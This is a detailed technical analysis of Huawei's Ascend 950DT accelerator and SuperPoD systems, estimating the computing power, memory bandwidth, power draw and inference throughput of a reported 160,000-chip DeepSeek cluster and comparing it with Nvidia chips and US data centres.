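Lockwood, whose technical notes summarise Huawei's white paper on the Ascend 950, lists three grades of the 950DT, with 36, 32 or 28 cores for matrix arithmetic. Huawei offers the chip with 144 or 96 gigabytes of memory, and the memory speed is 4 terabytes per second in all versions.

Dividing the totals on Huawei's product pages by the number of chips identifies the grades, which the pages do not name. Huawei rates a 64-chip cabinet of the Atlas 950 SuperPoD at 58.8 petaflops in FP8, or 0.92 petaflops per chip, and the eight-chip Atlas 650E server at 6.43 petaflops, or 0.80 per chip. Lockwood lists the same speeds for the 32-core and 28-core versions of the 950PR, which uses the same logic die as the 950DT.

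| Cores | FP8 per chip | FP4 per chip | Memory | Where Huawei lists it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 1.03 petaflops | 2.01 petaflops | 144 GB | White paper |
| 32 | 0.92 petaflops | 1.78 petaflops | 96 GB | SuperPoD cabinet |
| 28 | 0.80 petaflops | 1.56 petaflops | 96 GB | Atlas 650E server |

Chip designers often create such grades by switching off faulty cores, which lets them sell dies they would otherwise scrap. SMIC's yields are poor, so dies with all 36 cores working are probably scarce. Huawei does not explain why the memory is smaller, but Bloomberg's sources described a memory shortage as one of the limits on output.

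The loss of memory matters more to DeepSeek than the loss of computing power. V4-Pro's weights fit on seven chips with 144 gigabytes each, but need ten with 96 gigabytes. A single Atlas 650E server, with 768 gigabytes, cannot hold them. Two linked servers can, with 671 gigabytes left for users' caches.

### What the figures govern

The chip's FP8 and FP4 speeds mainly determine how fast it can train a model or read a long prompt. The 950DT differs most from the 910C in these formats, because the 910C has no FP8 or FP4 arithmetic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. The new chip is slower in 16-bit formats. Xu gave 300 petaflops for a machine with 384 Ascend 910Cs, presumably at 16-bit precision. That is 0.78 petaflops per chip, compared with 0.55 for the best 950DT.

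Epoch AI notes that the 950DT has less logic area than the 910C, which probably explains the drop. The 950DT therefore computes faster than the 910C only for models that work well with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. Huawei has also added its own format, HiF8, which Xu described as nearly as precise as 16-bit numbers and about as efficient as FP8.

FP4 also speeds up decode because the chip has less data to read for each token. A 4-bit weight takes up half as much memory as an 8-bit one, so storing weights in FP4 can nearly double the speed for a single user, even if the arithmetic is no faster.

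The 950DT can fetch as little as 128 bytes from memory at a time, while the 910C fetches at least 512. Programs that read many small pieces of data from different places therefore waste less memory bandwidth on the 950DT.

Link speed determines how well several chips can share one model. The roadmap's 2 terabytes per second is the total for both directions, since Lockwood lists 72 lanes of 112 gigabits per second, or about 1 terabyte per second each way. A chip can therefore receive data from its neighbours only a quarter as fast as it can read its own memory. Systems on sale use 1.68 of the 2 terabytes per second per chip.

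Huawei gives power figures only for complete systems. The Atlas 650E draws at most 14.5 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts for each accelerator, including its share of the ordinary processors, fans and network. A SuperPoD cabinet uses about 100 kilowatts, or 1.6 kilowatts per accelerator. The chip itself draws less, but a data centre has to supply the whole amount.

### Comparison with the 950PR and Nvidia's chips

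The 950DT uses Huawei's HiZQ 2.0 memory, which is faster than the HiBL 1.0 memory in the 950PR. HiBL 1.0 holds up to 128 gigabytes and delivers up to 1.6 terabytes per second. Running Llama 3 8B in FP8, the 950PR would need 5 milliseconds to read the weights for each token, so a single user would get at most 200 tokens per second, compared with 500 on the 950DT. The two chips would process a 1,000-token prompt at almost the same speed, because arithmetic would be the limit.

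The table below shows the best version of each Huawei chip and uses Nvidia's published ratings for Nvidia chips. Its figures exclude the speedup from sparsity, which assumes that half of certain numbers in the model are zero and can be skipped. Nvidia often advertises figures that include this speedup and are twice as high. Link speeds are totals for both directions.

| Chip | FP8, petaflops | FP4, petaflops | Memory, GB | Memory speed, TB/s | Link speed, TB/s | FP8 operations per byte read |
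|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | 1.03 | 2.0 | 144 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 260 |
| Ascend 950PR | 0.92 | 1.8 | 128 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 570 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.30 | None | 96 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 74 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.98 | None | 80 | 3.35 | 0.9 | 590 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.98 | None | 141 | 4.8 | 0.9 | 410 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4.5 | 9 | 180 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 560 |
| Nvidia Rubin | About 17 | 35 | 288 | 22 | 3.6 | About 770 |

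The 950DT has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100 but faster and much larger memory. It matches the memory speed of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with earlier US rules on sales to China, and has three and a half times the H20's arithmetic speed. It has half the memory speed of the B200 and less than a quarter of its arithmetic speed. Rubin, the generation Nvidia scheduled for the second half of 2026, is even further ahead.

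The 950DT's low figure in the last column means it has high memory bandwidth relative to its computing speed, which suits decode. This supports the claim by Bloomberg's source that DeepSeek wants these chips for inference. A company that chose them over H100s for training would give up far more performance than one that chose them for inference.

Nvidia rates its eight-chip B200 server, the DGX B200, at about 14.3 kilowatts, almost exactly the same as the Atlas 650E. The DGX B200 provides 5.6 times the FP8 arithmetic but only twice the memory speed, so Huawei's disadvantage per watt is much smaller in decode than in prefill or training.

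All the ratings for the 950DT come from Huawei. Lockwood took them from the white paper and the speeches, and Epoch AI and Tom's Hardware repeat the figures from the 2025 roadmap. None of them reports an independent measurement. Huawei states that the Atlas 650E's actual arithmetic speed may deviate from the theoretical figure by less than 1%, but does not say which test it means. A test that only multiplies large tables of numbers can come close to the theoretical maximum, while running a real model also involves delays from memory and from other chips.

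On paper, the 910C has roughly 80% of an H100's 16-bit arithmetic speed and 95% of its memory speed, but Tom's Hardware's *Huawei’s Ascend and Kunpeng progress* cites reports from China that it delivers only about 60% of an H100's performance in inference. Immature software may account for much of the difference. The 950DT could fall short of its specifications by more or less than this, since its cores and number formats differ from the 910C's.

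### How Huawei joins the chips

Huawei's UnifiedBus protocol connects accelerators, CPUs and storage in the same way whether they are in one cabinet or many. In an ordinary cluster, the eight or so accelerators in a server exchange data over fast direct links, but data between servers travels over a slower network, and software has to pack it into messages at one end and unpack them at the other.

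UnifiedBus lets a processor read or write another machine's memory directly by address, much as it does its own. Huawei gives a limit of 256 terabytes for this shared address space in the Atlas 950 SuperPoD. The accelerators in a 1,024-chip system have 98 terabytes in total, which leaves room for much of the ordinary server memory. A chip could fetch a user's cache from elsewhere instead of recomputing it, though the data would arrive more slowly than from the chip's own memory.

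The smallest systems connect every chip directly to every other. Each 950DT has 18 ports, and each port carries 112 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. Huawei gives 784 gigabytes per second per chip for a single Atlas 650E, which corresponds to seven ports, one for each of the other seven chips. Joining two servers raises the figure to 1.68 terabytes per second, which corresponds to 15 ports, one for each of the other 15 chips.

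Thousands of chips can't all be linked directly to one another, so larger systems use switches. As Xu described it, a full Atlas 950 SuperPoD would have 8,192 Ascend 950DTs in 128 cabinets, plus 32 cabinets of communications equipment, and would occupy 1,000 square metres. It would reach 8 exaflops (8,000 petaflops) in FP8. DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would be enough for about twenty SuperPoDs.

Copper cables can connect two cabinets at most, according to Xu, so the links between cabinets are optical. Huawei says these links reach more than 200 metres and that data takes 2.1 microseconds to get from a chip in one cabinet to a chip in another. This delay recurs many times per token in decode, because a mixture-of-experts model spread over many chips has to send each token's data to the chips holding the right parameters and bring the results back in every layer. For a model with 60 layers, 120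 transfers of 2.1 microseconds take about 0.25 milliseconds per token, which is small compared with the 20 milliseconds per token of a service that gives each user 50 tokens per second.

However, Huawei lists only two configurations on its product page, one with 64 chips and one with 1,024, and calls the latter the largest. The 8,192-chip machine may still follow. DeepSeek could run inference without it, since even V4-Pro needs only about ten chips to hold one copy of its weights.

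### What a SuperPoD makes up for and what it costs

A SuperPoD lets many weaker chips do the work of fewer strong ones if they can exchange data fast enough. The benefit should be largest in training. Huawei's rotating chairman, David Wang, said in a speech that communication takes up more than 40% of training time in 100,000-chip clusters built from conventional servers (杨, 2026, *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*). In a Huawei laboratory's simulation, building such a cluster from 4,096-chip SuperPoDs instead of eight-chip servers raised the share of rated arithmetic speed that goes into useful work by a factor of 2.75.

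The two numbers are hard to reconcile. If communication took 40% of the time and a SuperPoD eliminated all of it, training would run only 1.67 times as fast. A 2.75-fold speedup would require communication to take up 64% of the time, or some other improvement. The simulation also assumes SuperPoDs four times as large as the biggest 950 machine on the product page, so it is weak evidence of what DeepSeek would gain.

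Xu also gave speeds for the full SuperPoD of 4.91 million tokens per second in training and 19.6 million in inference, but did not name the model used. A small model can run many times faster than a large one, so these figures cannot be checked or compared.

Huawei would need far more chips and cabinets than Nvidia to provide the same computing power. Xu said that the SuperPoD would have 56.8 times as many processors as Nvidia's NVL144 system and 6.7 times its computing power. This counts each Rubin chip as two because it contains two large dies. Counting whole chips, Huawei would use 114 times as many as Nvidia, so one Rubin would provide as much computing power as about 17 Ascend 950DTs. Peddie's *Huawei 950 SuperCluster isn’t so super* compares 160 Huawei cabinets, with 16 exaflops in FP4, to five Nvidia cabinets with 18. At the lower FP4 rating for Rubin in the table above, Nvidia would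 need seven cabinets.

The 128 computing cabinets of a full SuperPoD would draw about 12.8 megawatts, not counting the communications cabinets and the building's cooling. High power use was also a problem in the previous generation. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which contains 384 Ascend 910Cs, offered more computing power than Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system but used 3.9 times as much electricity, according to TweakTown's *Huawei unveils next-gen Ascend 920 AI chip*. Cheap electricity in Ulanqab lowers the expense, but the chips still take up a large share of the site's gigawatt for the computing power they provide.

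Optical links need a module at each end to convert electrical signals into light and back. Huawei has not published how many modules an Atlas 950 SuperPoD uses. For its successor, the Atlas 960E, Huawei (2026) says that 4,096 chips would need 48,000 conventional modules, and that replacing these with a new design saves more than 550 kilowatts. If the 950 generation needs as many modules per unit of link speed, a full SuperPoD would have nearly 90,000, drawing at least a megawatt.

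Modules can also fail. If only one in a hundred failed each year, a machine with 90,000 modules would lose more than two a day. During a training run, a single broken link can hold up thousands of chips waiting for its data. When the machine is serving users, a broken link usually affects only the chips running one copy of the model.

Huawei has tried to make such faults harmless. The network detects a failed optical path within about 100 nanoseconds and switches to another, and a link can keep working at lower speed when one of its lanes fails. Xu said that these measures and redesigned components made the optical connections 100 times more reliable. Huawei claims that the Atlas 960E doubles the time between faults and achieves 99.8% availability, which would still leave each machine out of action for about 17 hours a year.

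### From the roadmap to the first clusters

In its September 2025 roadmap, Huawei scheduled the 950PR for the first quarter of 2026 and the 950DT and Atlas 950 SuperPoD for the fourth quarter. The 950PR arrived on time. Lockwood reports that the Atlas 350, a card with the 28-core version of the 950PR, went on sale on 20 March 2026.

Huawei showed the SuperPoD at trade fairs well before its planned launch. In March, it presented the system in Barcelona to customers outside China (Huawei, 2026), but Li (2026), in *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC*, described a July exhibition in Shanghai as its first public display. According to *华为全联接大会* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, the July exhibit was a real 1,024-chip machine, which may explain why Li called it the first.

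At the Huawei Connect conference on 17 September 2026, Wang announced that Ascend 950 SuperPoDs were in commercial use at scale, but did not say how many. 华尔街见闻 mistakenly gives a figure of more than 1,000, but 杨 and TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) both attribute that number to machines with the older 910C. A thousand SuperPoDs with 1,024 chips each would contain over a million 950DTs, more than Huawei could have made by then.

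The confirmed installations are much smaller than the one planned for Ulanqab. In September, Huawei and the Shanghai branch of the state-owned operator China Telecom opened a liquid-cooled cluster that can hold up to 1,024 Ascend 950DTs, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). Another followed in November in the southern port of Shantou, which cost 1 billion yuan ($150 million) and processes requests from users abroad. ServerNews calls the Shantou cluster the first to use the 950DT, although it also reports that the Shanghai one opened two months earlier. Either way, customers had the chip by the fourth quarter of 2026, so Huawei met the launch date on its roadmap.

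### The Ascend 960DT

The 950DT may not be Huawei's best chip for long. Wang said at Huawei Connect that the 960DT is due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of the 2025 roadmap. The 960PR is due in the third quarter.

| | Ascend 950DT | Ascend 960DT |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 1 petaflop | 2 petaflops |
| FP4 | 2 petaflops | 4 petaflops |
| Memory | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory speed | 4.0 TB/s | 9.6 TB/s |
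| Link speed | 2.0 TB/s | 2.2 TB/s |

The figures for the 960DT come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), which cites the British technology site The Register. Lockwood could not trace the 288-gigabyte figure to a Huawei document. But Xu's roadmap gave 4,460 terabytes of memory for a planned machine with 15,488 of the chips, or 288 gigabytes each, so the figure is probably right.

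If Huawei achieves these speeds, the 960DT will decode 2.4 times as fast as the 950DT for a single user, and about 67,000 of them would match the combined memory speed of 160,000 950DTs. DeepSeek would have fewer chips to connect and repair. But each 960DT uses twice as much memory, so DeepSeek would not need much less memory in total, and switching might not relieve a memory shortage.

The complete machines will also arrive later than the chip. 华尔街见闻 reports that Huawei plans to release the air-cooled version of the 960 SuperPoD in the third quarter of 2027 and the liquid-cooled one in the fourth, close to the earliest reported opening of the Ulanqab site. The largest version will have 4,096 chips instead of the 15,488 that Xu announced. To open on time, DeepSeek will probably have to start with the 950DT, but it could switch to the newer chip for later phases.

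## How much computing power 160,000 chips would provide

At Huawei's rated speeds, 160,000 Ascend 950DTs would perform 160 exaflops in FP8 (1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second), as much as about 81,000 Nvidia H100s. Their combined memory bandwidth would match that of 191,000 H100s, which is the better comparison for decode, the stage when a model generates its output. The chips would use about 30% to 45% of the site's one gigawatt of power. They would form one of the largest known Huawei clusters, but would have less than 6% of the arithmetic speed of the largest US data centre operating in late 2026.

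### Totals for the whole cluster

The totals are one chip's ratings multiplied by 160,000, so they depend on which version of the chip DeepSeek receives. The first column below uses the round figures in Xu's 2025 roadmap. The others use the slower versions in the systems listed on Huawei's product pages. A petabyte is a million gigabytes.

| | Roadmap version | SuperPoD cabinet version | Atlas 650E version |
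|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 arithmetic | 160 exaflops | 147 exaflops | 129 exaflops |
| FP4 arithmetic | 320 exaflops | 285 exaflops | 250 exaflops |
| Memory | 23 petabytes | 15 petabytes | 15 petabytes |
| Memory speed | 640 petabytes per second | 640 petabytes per second | 640 petabytes per second |

The slower versions would give DeepSeek up to a fifth less arithmetic capacity and a third less memory, but the same memory speed. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DTs Huawei ships in 2026 have 96 gigabytes of memory each. Most of DeepSeek's chips would probably arrive later, when Huawei may have more memory to put in them. The roadmap column is therefore best read as an upper limit for 160,000 chips, although DeepSeek reportedly wants "at least" that many.

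The chips would make up 19.5 full-size SuperPoDs, which would need 3,125 cabinets, including 2,500 for computing, and nearly 20,000 square metres of floor. They would make up 156 machines of the 1,024-chip size. The order would be just under a third of the size of the largest cluster that Huawei has announced for this chip, which has more than 520,000 950DTs, according to Lockwood.

The relevant total for V4-Pro is 160 exaflops, the FP8 figure. The model stores most of its weights in FP4 but multiplies them by numbers in FP8, and according to DeepSeek's technical report on V4, the peak speed of this mixed operation on existing hardware is the same as for FP8. To get anywhere near the FP4 total of 320 exaflops, DeepSeek would need a model that uses FP4 for both numbers in each multiplication.

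The cluster could repeat DeepSeek's last big pre-training run, for V4-Pro, in 17 hours at its full rated speed, or in about two days at a third of that speed. The run used 33 trillion tokens. With 49 billion parameters in use and six operations per parameter for each token, that comes to 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. The comparison only illustrates the cluster's computing power, since DeepSeek reportedly doesn't plan to train on these chips.

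### Converting the total into H100s

Analysts often convert clusters of different chips into a number of Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides a cluster's peak 8-bit arithmetic by that of one H100, which is 1.979 petaflops without sparsity:

160 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 81,000 H100s

Memory speed gives a much higher answer, because one H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second:

640 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (3.35 × 10¹²) ≈ 191,000 H100s

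The results differ because a 950DT has 51% of an H100's FP8 speed but 119% of its memory speed. Epoch AI based its standard measure on 8-bit arithmetic because most of the largest training runs use it, so the measure suits training. It also suits prefill, while memory speed suits decode. Epoch AI uses memory speed as a second measure when comparing Huawei's total output with Nvidia's.

A real service does both prefill and decode. A 950DT would need about twice as long as an H100 for prefill and 16% less time for decode. If an H100 would spend half its time on each, the whole job would take a 950DT 1.41 times as long, and the cluster would match about 114,000 H100s.

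| Work | Roadmap version | SuperPoD cabinet version | Atlas 650E version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited by FP8 arithmetic | 81,000 H100s | 74,000 | 65,000 |
| Half prefill, half decode | 114,000 | 107,000 | 97,000 |
| Limited by memory speed | 191,000 | 191,000 | 191,000 |

DeepSeek could get closer to the higher figure by using the 950DTs only for decode and sending prompts to other chips, such as the 950PR. The reports don't say whether it intends to.

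### Why the real output would be lower

The conversions compare rated speeds, which no chip sustains for long. How close the chips get depends partly on how well software divides the work among them, keeps their memory busy and sends data while other calculations are running. Epoch AI notes that the choice of inference software alone can change the speed of identical hardware more than tenfold. It considers Huawei's software far less mature than Nvidia's, so the cluster would probably be slower in practice than its H100-equivalent rating.

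Chips can also sit idle while they wait for data from the network. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's design connects 64 chips in a cabinet, 16 cabinets in a group of 1,024 chips, and eight such groups in a full SuperPoD. Neighbouring chips have the most direct connections, while data for distant chips passes through links that many others share. Each chip is rated to exchange data with the network at 1 terabyte per second each way, but Huawei does not guarantee that speed across the whole machine. In inference, DeepSeek could keep most of the traffic on the shorter links, because a copy of V4-Pro fits inside one cabinet.

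Some chips will also be idle or under repair at any given time. Epoch AI estimates that, for these reasons, AI data centres typically draw 60–80% of their power capacity on average. A service built to handle its busiest hour has spare chips at night, which may be why DeepSeek charges less outside peak hours.

### How fast the chips could run V4-Pro

V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters would take up 800 gigabytes at exactly 4 bits each and fit on six 950DTs, which have 144 gigabytes of memory each. The actual download is 865 gigabytes, so it needs seven chips.

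The download is larger because not all the parameters are in FP4. According to DeepSeek's description of the model, its "experts" are in FP4 and most other parameters are in FP8. Experts are small networks within each layer, and they contain most of the parameters, as in other mixture-of-experts models. Each layer uses only a few of its experts for each token. In V4-Pro, it uses six selected from 384, plus one shared expert that is always used, according to architecture notes on GitHub.

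These figures are enough to estimate how much data the chips must read for each token. Let *R* be the number of parameters, in billions, in the experts that compete to be chosen, and *N* the number in the rest of the model, which every token uses:

*R* + *N* = 1,600

(6 ÷ 384) × *R* + *N* = 49

This gives an *R* of about 1,576 billion and an *N* of about 24 billion. If the 24 billion are in FP8, they take up 24 gigabytes, which leaves about 841 gigabytes for the experts. (At exactly 4 bits, the experts would need 788 gigabytes; the difference is probably the scaling factors that FP4 formats store alongside the numbers.) For each token, the chips have to read a 64th of the experts, or 13 gigabytes, plus the 24 gigabytes that every token needs, for a total of about 37.5 gigabytes.

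Together, seven 950DTs can read 28 terabytes per second. They would need 1.3 milliseconds to read 37.5 gigabytes, so a single user would get at most about 750 tokens per second. In practice the limit would be lower, because the chosen experts may sit on only two or three of the seven chips, leaving the others with little to read, and because passing data between the chips takes time. However, V4 has a module that predicts further tokens ahead, and when a prediction is right, the chips can produce more than one token each time they read the weights.

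Batching works less well for V4-Pro than for an ordinary model because different users' tokens need different experts, so the chips have to read more data as the batch grows. If each token's experts were random, the share of experts that a batch of *n* users needs would be 1 − (1 − 6/384)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to one copy of the model on seven chips and leaves out the time to read users' caches.

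| Users in the batch | Experts read | Data read per step | Time per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 37.5 GB | 1.3 ms | 750 | 750 |
| 16 | 22% | 212 GB | 7.6 ms | 130 | 2,100 |
| 64 | 64% | 558 GB | 20 ms | 50 | 3,200 |
| 256 | 98% | 850 GB | 30 ms | 33 | 8,400 |
| 1,024 | 100% | 865 GB | 31 ms | 32 | 33,000 |

Increasing the batch from one user to 64 makes each user's answer 15 times slower but raises total output only about fourfold. Increasing it from 64 to 1,024 raises total output tenfold and cuts each user's speed by only about a third, because at 64 users the chips are already reading most of the model's experts. DeepSeek therefore has a strong reason to use very large batches.

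The next limit is the chips' arithmetic speed. Each token takes about 98 billion operations, so seven chips rated at one petaflop each can produce at most 71,000 tokens per second. They would reach that limit with a batch of about 2,200 users. Beyond that batch size, adding users would not raise total output, and faster arithmetic would help more than faster memory. The comparison to 81,000 H100s would then be fairer, even for decode.

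The same calculation gives the whole cluster 17 million tokens per second if every group of seven chips serves a single user, and 1.6 billion if arithmetic speed is the only limit. These figures differ almost a hundredfold, so the number of chips alone is a poor guide to how many users DeepSeek could serve.

Memory will keep the batches smaller than DeepSeek might like. Seven chips have 143 gigabytes left for caches, or only 140 megabytes for each of 1,024 users. DeepSeek designed V4 to reduce this problem. According to its technical report, V4-Pro's cache for a million-token conversation is only 10% the size of the earlier V3.2 model's.

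Spreading one copy of the model over more chips also helps. A SuperPoD cabinet with 64 chips of 96 gigabytes has 6,144 gigabytes of memory. If it held six separate copies on ten chips each, those 60 chips would have a total of 570 gigabytes left for caches. With a single copy spread over the whole cabinet, about 5,280 gigabytes would be free, and the 64 chips could read all the weights in 3.4 milliseconds. This requires more communication between chips, since nearly every token has to be sent to experts on other chips. The arrangement is known as wide expert parallelism, and Epoch AI lists it among the uses that could benefit from Huawei's large SuperPoDs.

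V4-Pro will probably be out of date by the time the site opens. The newer V4.1-Flash uses 8 or 16 billion parameters at a time, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). In DeepSeek's own tests, its base version performed about as well overall as V4-Pro's, with a much smaller cache. V4.1-Flash needs a third to a sixth as much arithmetic per token as V4-Pro, so the cluster's arithmetic limit would rise from 1.6 billion tokens per second to between 5 and 10 billion. Switching to a more efficient model could therefore add more capacity than doubling the number of chips.

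### How much of the gigawatt the chips would use

Huawei's complete systems draw 1.6 to 1.8 kilowatts per chip, so the servers for 160,000 chips would need between 250 and 290 megawatts.

The site also needs power for equipment outside the servers, such as network switches and storage. Epoch AI multiplies server power by 1.14 to account for this equipment, which raises the range to 285–331 megawatts. This factor comes partly from an Nvidia design and may be too low for Huawei's machines. A full SuperPoD has one communications cabinet for every four computing cabinets. If each communications cabinet drew as much power as a computing cabinet, the factor would be 1.25.

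Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger gives almost the same power per chip. Epoch AI expects a new building there to hold 76,000 950DTs and add 135 megawatts of computing equipment, or 1.78 kilowatts per chip. That is 1.14 times the SuperPoD cabinet's power per chip, so Epoch AI probably started from the same Huawei rating. Its estimate therefore does not independently confirm the figure.

Cooling and power conversion require additional power. Epoch AI assumes that a site's maximum power is 1.2 times that of its computing equipment at large cloud companies and 1.4 times at others. Ulanqab's cold air makes the lower figure more plausible, though a site has to be built for its hottest days rather than average ones.

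| | Based on the SuperPoD cabinet | Based on the Atlas 650E |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 250 MW | 290 MW |
| All computing equipment | 285 MW | 331 MW |
| Whole site, factor of 1.2 | 342 MW | 397 MW |
| Whole site, factor of 1.4 | 399 MW | 463 MW |

If the reported gigawatt is the site's total power, the chips would use between 34% and 46% of it. If it covers only computing equipment, they would use between 29% and 33%. Either way, more than half of the gigawatt would be left for other uses, in line with the September reports. DeepSeek would need roughly 350,000 to 560,000 Ascend 950DTs to use the whole gigawatt.

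### Whether it would be one of the largest Huawei clusters

Bloomberg's phrase "one of the largest" holds up, but several other sites would be as large or larger.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's own data centre at Horinger can already theoretically perform 1.6 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second, the same as the roadmap total for 160,000 950DTs. It expects another building to add 23,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026, and the building with 950DTs to bring the site's total to 141,000 in February 2028. The 2028 figure is the right comparison because DeepSeek's chips would start running at about the same time.

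Epoch AI's measure slightly overstates Horinger's lead, however. The older Ascend chips there have no FP8 arithmetic, so their 8-bit speed must be for integers (whole numbers), and a model written for FP8 would have to be converted to use it. Comparing memory speed avoids this problem. If the older buildings contain only 910Cs, Horinger's memory in early 2028 would be as fast as that of about 214,000 H100s, only about an eighth more than the 191,000 for DeepSeek's cluster.

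These comparisons are rough. Epoch AI reports that 80% of its estimates of a site's power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and an error of that size could put either site ahead. Epoch AI also counts neighbouring buildings with the same owner or operator as one data centre, even if no network connects them. Horinger may therefore consist of several smaller clusters, though DeepSeek's site could too.

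Huawei is also working on a larger cluster. On 17 September 2026, Xu and Liao Heng, chief scientist at Huawei's chip design subsidiary HiSilicon, answered journalists' questions at Huawei Connect. *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026), an account of the session by the Chinese chip-industry news site 芯智讯, reports that Huawei was then deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 cards. If the cards are 950DTs, the cluster would match 129,000 H100s in FP8 arithmetic and 306,000 in memory speed, both 1.6 times the figures for DeepSeek's 160,000 chips.

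Liao said that such clusters are for training. Current models have reached 5 trillion parameters, and Liao expects six or seven Chinese laboratories to work on models with 10 to 40 trillion over the next two years. The power supply also determined the clusters' size. Liao considers about 200,000 chips a fairly conservative number for one Chinese data-centre campus. At about 2.1 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would need 430 megawatts. DeepSeek's planned 160,000 chips are within what Huawei thinks one campus can power.

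The 256,000-card cluster was probably far from complete in September. Xu told the same journalists that large-scale supply of 950DT SuperPoDs would begin only at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The account does not name the customer or the location, so some of these cards could be meant for DeepSeek. But the reported purposes differ, and DeepSeek's site was not due to open for at least another year.

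| Cluster or site | Chips | H100-equivalents in 8-bit arithmetic | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's planned 950DTs at Ulanqab | 160,000 Ascend 950DT | 81,000 | Late 2027 or later |
| Huawei Horinger | Ascend 910B and 910C | 81,000 | November 2026 |
| Huawei Horinger | The same, plus 76,000 Ascend 950DT | 141,000 | February 2028 (projected) |
| VNET's Bayin campus, Ulanqab | Probably Ascend 910C | 123,000 | 2026 |
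| Huawei's 256,000-card cluster | Probably Ascend 950DT | 129,000 | Being deployed in September 2026 |

DeepSeek's cluster could therefore rank fourth on this list in 2028, behind sites whose chips or size are partly guesswork. The list may also be missing other sites. AAP's *Huawei Cloud* mentions liquid-cooled Huawei data centres in Guizhou and Anhui provinces as well as Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (plausible range 30% to 79%), so it could easily have missed a large Chinese site.

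Other Chinese chipmakers are building clusters of similar size. In July 2026, Sugon exhibited the Dawning 8000 in Shanghai. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) calls it the country's first domestically produced 100,000-card cluster. It does not use Huawei's chips, and its computing power can't be compared with that of DeepSeek's planned cluster unless the speed of its cards is known.

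### Comparison with US data centres

The largest US site, according to Epoch AI, is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. It can do as much arithmetic as 1,475,000 H100s, 18 times as much as DeepSeek's planned chips. The fifth-largest can do more than nine times as much as DeepSeek's chips. These US sites are already running, while most of DeepSeek's cluster would not be running until 2028, when the largest US sites will probably be even larger.

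Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that a Google site in Nebraska will have 316 megawatts of computing equipment in January 2028, about as much as the 160,000 Huawei chips would need. Google's chips could do as much arithmetic as 503,000 H100s, six times as much as DeepSeek's at the same date. With another building, the projection rises to the equivalent of 904,000 H100s by July 2028.

| Site | Date | Computing equipment | H100-equivalents in 8-bit arithmetic |
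|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | Late 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | Late 2026 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | Late 2026 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | Late 2026 | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | Late 2026 | 636 MW | 769,000 |
| Google Omaha | January 2028 (projected) | 316 MW | 503,000 |
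| DeepSeek's planned 950DTs | Late 2027 or later | 285–331 MW | 81,000 |

DeepSeek's cluster is closer to Colossus 2 in memory speed than in arithmetic speed, but the gap is still large. Nvidia's B200 has 2.3 times the FP8 speed of an H100 and 2.4 times its memory speed, so a data centre full of B200s has about the same number of H100-equivalents on either measure. If Colossus 2 consisted of B200s, DeepSeek's cluster would have about 12% of its memory speed, which matters most for decode, and 5.5% of its arithmetic speed, which matters most for training and prefill.

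## How DeepSeek's models run on Huawei chips

DeepSeek has served part of its API from Huawei chips since V4's launch in April 2026, but there is no good evidence that it has pre-trained a model on them. Other developers have shown that training on Chinese chips is possible, but it needs more arithmetic, more new software and far more reliability than inference. It therefore makes sense for DeepSeek to use the Ascend 950DT only for serving users.

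### Why a training chip suits inference

Huawei designed the 950DT for both decode and training because both need fast memory and fast links between chips, according to TrendForce. A company that only wants to serve users still has a good reason to buy it, since the cheaper 950PR has less than half the memory speed. DeepSeek's choice of the 950DT therefore doesn't indicate that it plans to train on the chips.

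The 950DT is also much more competitive in inference. Tech Buzz China estimated how many 950DTs would match one GB300, a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

| Basis of comparison | Ascend 950DTs per GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory size and speed | About 2 |
| Arithmetic speed in the same number format | About 5 |
| Output in inference | 2.9–3.3 |
| Output in training | 8–10 |

The last two rows are estimates from a model of the systems, not measurements. The training figure is higher than the gap in arithmetic speed because it includes time lost to communication and failures.

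Huawei's figures suggest that the 950DT is no better for training than its predecessor, the 910C. Convequity's *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data* reports Huawei's claim that the full Atlas 950 SuperPoD trains 17 times as fast as the CloudMatrix 384. But the SuperPoD has 21 times as many chips (8,192 instead of 384), so each 950DT would train only 80% as fast as a 910C. This may be because the 950DT is slower at 16-bit calculations, in which case a model trained in FP8 would do better.

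Chip failures also do more damage in training than in serving users. If each of the 160,000 chips failed once every five years on average, the cluster would have 88 failures a day. If all the chips were training one model and each failure stopped the run for ten minutes, the run would lose almost 15 hours a day. If the chips instead served users in groups of 64, each failure would stop only one of 2,500 groups, and the cluster would lose about 0.02% of its output.

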